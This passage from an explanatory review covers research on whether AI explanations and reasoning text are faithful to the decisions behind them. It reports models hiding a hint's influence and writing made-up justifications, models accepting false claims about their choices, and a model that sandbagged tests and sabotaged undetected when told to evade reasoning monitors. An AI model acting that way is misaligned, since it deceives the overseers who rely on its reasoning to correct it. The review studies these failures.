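| Nothing | 78.7% | – |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | none |
| The reason for some other prompt | 80.3% | 42% |
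| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% |

A substantial part of the gain remained when the reasons came from other prompts and so could not have explained the verdicts. The rest depended on the matching reason, so the content of a reason can affect the features that the verdict uses. Some of the improvement may also come from a weak baseline, since the model without reasons gained 1.67 points when the researchers halved its learning rate (the size of its training steps). The improvement in verdicts is not evidence that the written reasons are faithful.

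Veerubhotla and colleagues tried to link the explanation to the answer by adding a term to the loss. They trained the network that writes explanations to be as uncertain as possible about what to write when the label is hidden, so that it learns to rely on the label. This pushes the explanation to argue for the label that the network chose. They present the method as a way to make explanations faithful, but it does nothing to connect the explanation with whatever led the network to choose that label.

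### Searching for contradictions

One way to expose bad explanations is to look for two that cannot both be true. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, built an automatic search for them. They applied it to the best explanation writer from the e-SNLI work, which writes the explanation first and derives the label from it. The search has four steps:

1. Train a reverse network that reads a premise and an explanation and reconstructs the hypothesis.
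2. Take an explanation that the original network has written and turn it into statements that contradict it. A program does this by deleting "not" or by moving the content into a sentence pattern typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement and the original premise to the reverse network, which produces a new hypothesis.
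4. Give the premise and the new hypothesis to the original network, and check whether its explanation now matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

In one case, the premise was that a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network generated the answer "entailment" and the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it generated the answer "contradiction" and the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

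Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct. The researchers judged 82% of the new hypotheses in a sample of 100 to be realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the distinct contradictions involve realistic hypotheses, equal to 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search used few rules and counted only exact matches. But such cases are hard to find by chance, and the researchers found none in three separate attempts to look for them by hand.

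*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to answer-first models, including the 220-million-parameter version of WT5. The new program could also insert "not" and replace adjectives with their opposites and nouns with unrelated ones. It found contradictions for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test pairs in 40 minutes, whereas the older search took ten days and found them for 2.19%. Given a premise about a man riding a dirt bike and the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", WT5 answered "entailment" because "A dirt bike is a motorbike." When the hypothesis was "The man is riding a motorbike", it answered "contradiction" because "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

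More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On commonsense questions, people rated WT5's explanations 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and those of another system, CAGE, 0.43. Yet the search found contradictions for more of WT5's test items (0.95%) than CAGE's (0.42%).

According to Camburu and colleagues, a contradiction between explanations proves that an explanation is unfaithful, that the network decided badly in at least one of the two cases, or both, but it does not show which. They imagine a system that explains one answer about a picture by mentioning a dog and another by saying there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the decisions.

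The snowboarding network computed its label from the explanation alone, so the false sentence about snowboarding led to the wrong label. WT5 answered "contradiction" before it wrote that a dirt bike is not a motorbike, so that sentence might describe the mistake behind the answer, or WT5 might have produced it only to fit the answer.

Finding no contradictions would not prove that the explanations are faithful either. A network that bases its decisions on the word "napping" but always writes a correct comparison of the two sentences would never contradict itself. So making explanations more consistent does not necessarily make them more faithful. When Jang and colleagues added relevant facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle, the share of WT5's test pairs with contradictions fell from 12.88% to 11.45%. The facts may have improved WT5's decisions, its explanations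 or both.

### Justifying an answer in current practice

Newer models have overtaken both the 2018 network and WT5, but researchers still use the answer-first format, which Sun calls "predict-then-explain". In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5 and OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, to output a label and then an explanation. They tested the fine-tuned models on 19 datasets not used in the fine-tuning, including some for fact-checking and for detecting false claims in summaries. Small samples of the training data often worked about as well as the full datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the explanations of 13 selected models average scores between 0.41 and 0.68.

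Those raters saw only explanations of correct answers. For wrong answers, Yang and colleagues relied on an automatic score, and they found that models that predicted labels more accurately also wrote explanations that scored higher. But they computed the score against the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong decision would tend to score badly even if it were clear and faithful.

Larger models often need only a prompt to explain an answer after giving it. A typical prompt, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), asks for an answer copied from a given text, followed by one to three sentences explaining it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks the model to justify an answer it has already produced, without changing that answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) excludes the answer-first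 format from its accuracy comparison because the label comes first whether or not an explanation follows.

When researchers still train on reference explanations, another language model has often written them. In the study of safe and unsafe prompts, a larger model wrote each reason after seeing the label a person had assigned. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, similarly had a model explain the correct answers to questions about images, then used the explanations for training. This is cheaper than hiring thousands of workers, but the model, like the e-SNLI workers, is justifying an answer that someone else supplied.

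Models can also justify answers they did not choose. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the same model explain the correct answers. They wanted examples for later prompts, and these explanations worked better on average than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers. A model that can justify either answer on request could also justify its actual answer without drawing on what led to it.

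Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models detect that an answer they are asked to defend is not their own. Fifteen language models each chose the better of two responses and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked what made it stronger. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first described a response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then accepted that it had chosen that response and described it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

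Some of the models that noticed the switch seem to have done so by rereading their own reasons. When Wu had them state only their choice in the first step, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Six models almost always noticed either way, probably because they could still reread their choice. In a similar test on people, Wu secretly swapped the response they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91% of the swaps.

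These results show that a model can produce a fluent justification with no decision behind it, but not how often its explanations of real decisions are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines explanations of real decisions. Six leading models judged which text a teenager had written, were told the right answer, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 brought up stereotypes in 68 of its 114 sessions, far more than any other model, yet in a related test it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. The study concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as an account of how the model reached its judgment. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because if DeepSeek V4 did rely on stereotypes more than the others, its explanation was accurate, even though it came after the model had learned the right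 answer.

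## Making the answer depend on the explanation

One proposed remedy for unfaithful explanations is to make the decision depend on them. In a pipeline, one network produces the explanation and a second makes the decision from that explanation alone. If the second network reads only "the salary is too low for the amount requested", the applicant's postcode can't affect the decision unless the sentence somehow carries that information. The guarantee depends on what the first network is allowed to pass on, which can be an extract from the input, scores for a fixed list of concepts, or free text.

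### Deciding from an extract

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a system of this kind in 2016 for classifying documents. One network reads the whole document and marks each word "keep" or "discard". A second network then classifies the document from the kept words alone, and those words serve as the explanation. Training lowers the classification loss plus a penalty on the choice of words, without which the first network could keep everything. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used this form of the penalty for a document of L words:

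λ₁ · max(0, K/L − d) + λ₂ · S/(L − 1)

K is the number of kept words, d is the share of the document that the network may keep without penalty, and S is the number of times the marking switches between "keep" and "discard". The first term favours short extracts and the second favours unbroken phrases.

This system is hard to train because keeping a word is an all-or-nothing choice, which the algorithm can't improve by small adjustments. It has to sample many extracts and reinforce those that lead to good classifications. Jain and colleagues trained the system five times on short sentences from film reviews, each time from a different random starting point. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

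Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full documents, and use it to score how much each word matters.
2. Keep only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage, for example 20% of the document.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The scores in step 1 need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the extract explains the decisions of the new one, which receives only the extract. Accuracy fell surprisingly little on full-length film reviews, where FRESH scored 0.94 using 30% of each review, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. The loss was larger on the short sentences, where 20% of the text is three or four words and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

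FRESH guarantees that no word outside the extract directly influenced the final classifier. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't show how the classifier used the extracted words or why the extractor chose them.

The extractor's choice of words can determine the classifier's answer. Suppose a review calls the acting "superb" and the plot "tedious". The extractor processes the whole review, predicts that it is positive because it mentions a popular director, and extracts "superb". The classifier receives only "superb" and predicts "positive". The extract accurately shows what the classifier received, but the extractor had already determined the answer for a reason that the extract omits. When both networks train together, they could even develop a code, such as extracting a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. Separate training stops the extractor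 from adapting to the classifier, but the classifier can still learn from any pattern in the extractor's choices.

An extract can also support a decision without having caused it. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify 100 film reviews from extracts. The participants got 92% right with unbroken passages from FRESH, but still got 84% right with passages chosen at random. Most of a film review expresses the same opinion, so many different extracts would justify the same label.

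### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model replaces the extract with scores for a fixed list of concepts. The first part of the network computes the scores from the input, c = g(x), and the second computes the decision from the scores alone, y = f(c). For a loan, the concepts might be "high debt", "insufficient salary" and "short time in the job". If f is a weighted sum, a loan officer can see how much each concept contributed. The officer can also correct a wrong score and watch the decision change, which isn't possible with an explanation that the network writes afterwards.

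The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to decision. The first part could compute "high debt" from the postcode, just as a network might predict "red fruit" from a fruit bowl.

The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so a network could give indebted applicants from the north 0.93 for "high debt" and those from the south 0.91. If both parts train together to predict the decision, the second part can learn to use that difference. Passing on only "yes" or "no" removes the decimals, but combinations of concepts can still encode extra information, since twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations and the decision has only two outcomes.

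### One explanation for each possible answer

Free text can carry even more information. Camburu and colleagues, who collected the e-SNLI explanations, also built a pipeline in which one network writes an explanation and another infers the label from it. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that this order is misleading because the first network learns to explain the correct label, so it must work out the label before it can write a suitable explanation. Explanations in e-SNLI also have a typical form for each label, such as "X does not mean Y", which usually goes with "neutral". The second network can infer the label from this form without using the argument, in which case the first network has effectively produced both the label and the justification.

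NILE, their alternative, has three explanation writers, one for each label. Each learns only from explanations of its own label and has to argue for that label whatever the input. For the adult who holds a stick and the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed, the writers might produce:

- entailment: "An adult holding a stick is an adult walking away."
- neutral: "An adult holding a stick is not necessarily walking away."
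- contradiction: "A person who holds a stick is not empty-handed."

Another network scores the three explanations, and the label whose explanation scores highest becomes the answer. Every writer produces an explanation supporting its label on every input, so the existence of an explanation for "contradiction" no longer reveals the answer.

In the strict version, the scoring network sees only the explanations. The best design of this kind labelled 88.1% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 91.5% for a classifier that read only the sentence pair. Letting the scoring network see the sentence pair as well recovered most of the difference, but it again allowed the network to bypass the explanations. The network could recognise a "contradiction" explanation by its form, then judge from the two sentences alone whether they contradicted each other.

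To block this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples that paired the two sentences with explanations of the right label taken from other pairs. The network had to score these below the real explanation. They then tested the effect by swapping in other pairs' explanations of the same label:

| Scoring network, which also sees the sentence pair | Accuracy with its own explanations | Accuracy with swapped explanations |
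|---|---|---|
| Trained without mismatched explanations | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| Trained with mismatched explanations | 91.3% | 35.3% |

Without the extra training, the content of the explanations hardly mattered, even though the network's design forced it to read them. With the training, swapping in explanations from other sentence pairs cut accuracy almost to the one in three expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the content now affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the network follows the argument. Explanations from other pairs mention other people and objects, so the network could check only for that mismatch and still decide from the sentence pair. Kumar and Talukdar accept that other shortcuts may remain, and say NILE's main advantage is that it makes them easy to test for.

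The design also has drawbacks. On text unlike its training data, NILE was right about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier that ignored explanations. It also needs a short list of labels that apply to every input, which open questions don't have. And NILE moves the decision from the explanation writers to the scoring network, but nothing explains why that network scores one explanation higher than another.

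### How much of the answer reaches the reader

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared free-text pipelines with joint models that write the answer before the explanation. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of T5, the model behind WT5. In the pipeline, one copy of T5 learned to write explanations from the question without seeing an answer. A second copy, the reader, learned to choose the answer using only explanations written by people.

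One item in CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions, asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The reader sees this sentence and the three options, but not the question. The researchers measured how often it found the correct answer from each kind of explanation, and trained another reader that also saw the question:

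| What the reader sees | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline explanation | 53.47% | 45.45% | 89.11% |
| Joint-model explanation | 62.00% | 53.15% | 90.52% |
| Human explanation | 84.84% | 68.63% | 97.67% |
| Human explanation and the question | 90.42% | 80.84% | 98.72% |

The reader is the second half of the pipeline, so 53.47% is also the whole pipeline's accuracy on CoS-E v1.0. Each question there has three options, so guessing would get a third right. Accuracy was higher with the joint model's explanations, at 62.00%. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that to write explanations that indicate the right answer, a network needs to learn from answers. The gap was small on e-SNLI, which has many more training examples for each label.

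With human explanations, adding the question raised accuracy by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11, so even a good explanation often leaves out something the reader needs. People write explanations for someone who already knows the question. A pipeline that hides the question therefore gives its second network a different and sometimes harder task. The increase on e-SNLI was only 1.05 points, probably because workers had instructions to write explanations that made sense on their own.

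These figures don't show that joint models are more faithful. For the hamburger question, the joint model wrote that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The reader can easily pick "have fun" from that, but only because the sentence repeats the answer.

When the reader could see the question, the generated explanations made it less accurate. On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations raised the reader's accuracy by 21.26 points compared with the question alone, but the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6.21 points and the pipeline's by 12.11. Making a decision depend on generated explanations of this quality therefore makes the decision worse.

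### Two checks on joint models

Because pipelines performed poorly, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that a joint model's answer and explanation are connected anyway. Their first check, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If noise that ruins the explanation leaves the answer intact, or the reverse, the mechanisms behind them can't be closely linked.

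The answers and explanations failed together. On CoS-E v1.0, both were stable up to a noise variance of 15 and had broken down at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at 15, but at 20 it produced fragments of the question and "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results. However, noise strong enough to make the input unreadable would ruin both at about the same point even if unconnected mechanisms produced them.

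The other check, feature importance agreement, tests whether the same input words matter to both the answer and the explanation. The researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change in each word would alter the model's score for its answer. They then removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most, retrained the model, and looked at its explanations. They also did the reverse, removing the words that mattered most to the explanation and looking at the answers. In both directions and on all three datasets, removing the important words did more damage than removing random ones.

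That rules out a model that answers from one part of the input and explains from a completely different part. It doesn't rule out the "napping" shortcut from the last section, because that word would affect both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that the two properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Reasoning text and planted hints

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer depends only loosely on that text, because the model can still see the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the text coming first doesn't mean it caused the answer. To test whether it did, the researchers cut the text off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The text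 may still be faithful, because a model could settle early and then describe its reasons accurately. Text that does affect the answer may still leave out other influences.

In 2025, Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. In others, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, and gave it the answer from that system. They kept only the cases where the model had used the hint, and checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint.

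Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The texts that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers expected that training on harder problems would make the model rely more on its reasoning text and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning text mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. The text often gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.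 Researchers have since trained models specifically to disclose such influences.

Exam questions don't normally come with hints, and these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without much reasoning. Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it is relying on. The experiment gives mixed support for this, since the models mentioned hints less often on the more difficult questions.

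### Contradictions on ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts to induce it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no". Each of 15 models answered every question ten times.

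Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" both when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, its reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the second, it instead wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something other than geography determined the answer.

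A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was one where this lean would produce the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs, or 0.04%, when it wrote a limited amount of reasoning before answering.

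A model might also give a film one release date when answering a question and a different date when answering the reversed question, so that both arguments ended in "yes". Arcuschin and colleagues concede that this may only be because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

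They found a different kind of gap in hard mathematics. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one combination of a, b and c for n = 2, found it failed, and declared after "careful examination of the constraints" that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step from the failed combination to the conclusion invalid.

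### Why 75% and 0.04% can both be right

Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It left out the hint in 75% of Anthropic's cases but gave contradictory justifications for 0.04% of Arcuschin and colleagues' question pairs. The rates differ mostly because their denominators differ. Anthropic counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, including the great majority where they detected no hidden influence.

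In a hypothetical example, a model answers 10,000 questions, and a hidden influence determines 100 of the answers. The model's explanations mention the influence in 25 of these cases and omit it in 75. Anthropic's method divides the 75 omissions by the 100 influenced answers, which gives an unfaithfulness rate of 75%. Dividing by all 10,000 questions gives 0.75%. If only 10 of the omissions also led to contradictions clear enough to meet strict criteria, counting only those would lower the rate to 0.1% of all questions.

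The studies also look for different things. Reversed questions reveal a lean towards "yes" or "no", but not a bias that survives the reversal. A model that assumes the more famous of two films is the newer one would answer both versions consistently, so its bias would not be counted. Hints are a stronger and stranger influence than most questions contain. Neither figure therefore estimates how often reasoning text is unfaithful in everyday use. Anthropic's figure suggests that when reasoning text doesn't mention an influence, this is weak evidence that the influence was absent. Arcuschin's figure suggests that blatant self-contradiction on simple factual questions had become rare in the best models of 2025.

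Small choices in method also affect the measured rates. When Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous questions from their dataset, the range fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

### Newer evidence on reasoning text

Studies from 2026 examine the reasoning text separately from the final answer, which may contain its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. A user who read only the final answer would see no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

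*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints in 99.3% of its reasoning texts and 79.9% of its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 95.5% and 72.5%. Anthropic's figure for R1 was 39%, but the difference may be due more to how acknowledgments were counted than to any real improvement. *Lie to Me* notes that its rates depend on the classifier used to detect acknowledgments, although the ranking of the models stays the same. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searches for keywords, which can appear in a text that mentions a professor's suggestion without saying that the suggestion decided the answer.

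Other researchers read models' activations to find out when a model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared the answer a simple classifier could read from the activations with the answer a reader could infer from the text so far. On MMLU, a broad exam, DeepSeek R1's activations often revealed its final answer well before the text did. By the study's measure, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-D, a set of much harder science questions. On those, the model seems to need the text to reach an answer, which partly supports Anthropic's suggestion about harder tasks. But a model can need its reasoning text and still leave a hint out of it, which may be why Anthropic saw fewer hints mentioned on difficult questions.

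Models also make practical choices early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the choice from the model's activations, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations to push the model towards the opposite choice reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning text often justified the new choice, even though the researchers' intervention had caused it.

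However, an early signal doesn't always mean the model has already chosen its answer. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), these classifiers may detect concepts that bear on the answer, such as whether a sentence is plausible, rather than a stored answer. In the one reasoning model in that study, the classifiers could predict the final answer to some extent, but altering the activations rarely changed that answer.

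Unfaithful text also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of ordinary prompts to see what affected a model's behaviour. It found texts that gave a wrong cause, and also texts that omitted important parts of the decision, so that nobody could have predicted the model's action from them.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Reasoning text is useful partly because a model can do only so much computation before it has to write something down. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loosens this limit with a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers. An ordinary language model passes its activations through its layers once to produce each word, while a looped model repeats some of those layers before producing the word. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B,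 a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps of computation per word.

A looped model still writes reasoning text. Raschka notes that it may write fewer intermediate steps, because more of the work happens in activations that nobody can read as text. He adds that using a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra uses looping. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains depth as how far a model can think before it has to write something down. If Pachocki is right, Astra must still write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. TechCrunch's report, which Ammon News carried as *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts*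 (2026), also describes the use of looping as limited. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood, as saying that he doesn't know whether Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worries that OpenAI could greatly increase looping later. Other researchers told Kahn (2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*) that competitors may copy the technique and take it further.

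Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

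It is unclear whether looping contributed to the decline. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly attributed the decline to more capable models, not a change of architecture. That is plausible, since a more capable model can do more before it writes and has more control over what it writes. But separating the two explanations would require comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model without looping, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to keep getting harder either way.

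## Training a second network on inputs and decisions

A bank that buys its credit model from another company can't retrain it to give reasons. But the bank can train an explainer network on its record of every application the model received and every decision the model made. Someone supplies a reference explanation e for each input x and decision y, and training lowers −log p(e | x, y).

The joint loss contains the same term, but here a separate network is trained on it. That network lacks the activations that WT5 can use when it explains its own answer. Two early systems, one for photographs of birds and one for a video game, show what such an explainer learns.

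### Captions that argue for a species

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways to explain why a network labels a photograph "western grebe". An introspective explanation might mention a highly activated filter inside the network, while a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. The researchers chose justifications because people who know little about computer vision can use them.

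Their data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five sentences about each photograph from an earlier project. The people who wrote these sentences were describing the birds, not explaining why a bird belonged to a species, so the reference explanations didn't contain any person's or network's reasons for a decision.

The target network named the right species for 84% of photographs. Its second-to-last layer turned each photograph into 8,192 numbers. The explainer received these numbers and the name of the species, and wrote a sentence one word at a time. The numbers were some of the target's activations, but the explainer used them as a compact version of the photograph. Nothing in its training concerned how the target got from those numbers to the species.

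A network trained only on descriptions tends to write sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species. To get sentences that single out one species, the researchers added a reward to the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C) − λ · E[p(C | s)]

Here, I is the photograph, C is the species, and w₀, w₁ and so on are the words of a human description. The explainer generates the sentence s, and E is the average over such sentences. A separate classifier, which takes only the sentence as input, estimates p(C | s), the probability of the correct species. The first term favours sentences that resemble human descriptions, and the second favours sentences from which a reader could guess the species.

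Training handles the second term by sampling, as in Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's system for choosing extracts. The algorithm samples a sentence and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. If the sentence classifier gives the correct species a probability of 0.01 for a sentence about grey wings and 0.4 for one about a red eye, the sentence about the eye counts 40 times as much in training.

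Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank:

| What the version received | Reward for identifying the species | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and species | yes | 2.78 |
| Species only | no | 2.92 |
| Photograph and species | no | 2.97 |
| Photograph only | no | 3.11 |
| Photograph only | yes | 3.22 |

The full system ranked first, but the differences are small, given that random ranking would give every version an average rank of 3. The bird watchers liked the runner-up nearly as much, although it used only the target network's label, not the photograph, and so produced the same sentence for every photograph of a species.

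The researchers also gave the explainer wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, the explainer wrote that the bird had "a red belly and a blue head", though the photograph showed neither. The explainer had learned which features go with which species, and it used them to justify the label it received.

A year later, *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) described a system meant to prevent such inventions. The explainer writes 100 candidate sentences, and the system finds the part of the photograph that best matches each phrase and scores the match. The scoring network, called a phrase critic, learned from pairs of descriptions in which one had a changed colour or size, such as "black head" for "red head". On 100 random photographs, 85% of the features in the chosen sentences matched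 the bird, compared with 79% when the system chose sentences by fluency alone. The sentences are more accurate about the bird, but the critic doesn't compare them with anything the target network did.

### Remarks from people playing Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between floating logs. A program can learn the game by estimating the long-term reward of each possible move (its "Q value") and choosing the move with the highest. An accurate explanation of a move might therefore be that it "had the highest Q value", but few players would find this helpful.

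In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed giving the explanation a person would most likely give if they were controlling the frog. They asked 12 people to think aloud while playing and matched the remarks to moves, which gave 225 pairs. These were too few to train on, and free remarks are hard to grade automatically, so the researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any situation in the game. They then trained the explainer on the grammar's sentences.

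They treated the task as translation. The explainer's encoder reads the positions of the frog, cars and logs before the move, the move itself, and the positions afterwards. Its decoder then writes a sentence word by word, giving more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the next word. As in machine translation, training makes the reference sentence more probable. Oddly, the explainer receives the outcome of the move, which the program did not have when it chose.

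The researchers graded each sentence by checking whether it came closest to the grammar rule that had produced the reference. It did in 69% to 80% of the test situations, depending on how crowded the map was, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. A high score means the explainer had learned when the researchers' rules apply. Because those rules came from people's remarks, the score doesn't measure how the program chose its moves.

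For the human ratings, 53 people imagined they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots that behaved identically but expressed themselves differently. One gave explanations from the trained network, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numerical values for them. Participants ranked the explaining robot first most often and the numerical one last most often, and all the differences between robots were statistically significant.

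One participant wrote that the explanations let them "get into" the robot's mind, and another that the robot felt like a friend. But the explaining robot chose its moves the same way as the others. If anything, the numerical robot came closest to showing how such a program decides. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations need not reflect the true decision process, but the participants' comments suggest that people treat them as if they do.

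In a sequel, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the explainer directly on players' remarks. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so players could explain it aloud. The researchers built one explainer that received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog and another that received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first explainer's output mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second's was "I moved right to be more centered".

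The frog's program can play well with only a limited view of the board, so the second explainer could cite things the program never used. People still tended to prefer its more detailed explanations, which they felt gave them a stable picture of how the program behaved.

### Two classifiers, one explanation

Given the same information, a current language model would write better sentences than either system, but it would have the same weakness. Two very small classifiers are enough to demonstrate this weakness.

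Suppose the classifiers have to tell western grebes from Laysan albatrosses using two facts about a photograph. Let r be 1 if the bird has a red eye and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be 1 if the bird is on water and 0 if it isn't. Each classifier computes a score and answers "grebe" if the score is above zero:

- Classifier A: 3r + w − 2
- Classifier B: r + 3w − 2

| Photograph | A's score and answer | B's score and answer |
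|---|---|---|
| Red eye, on water | 2, grebe | 2, grebe |
| Red eye, on land | 1, grebe | −1, albatross |
| Dark eye, on water | −1, albatross | 1, grebe |
| Dark eye, on land | −2, albatross | −2, albatross |

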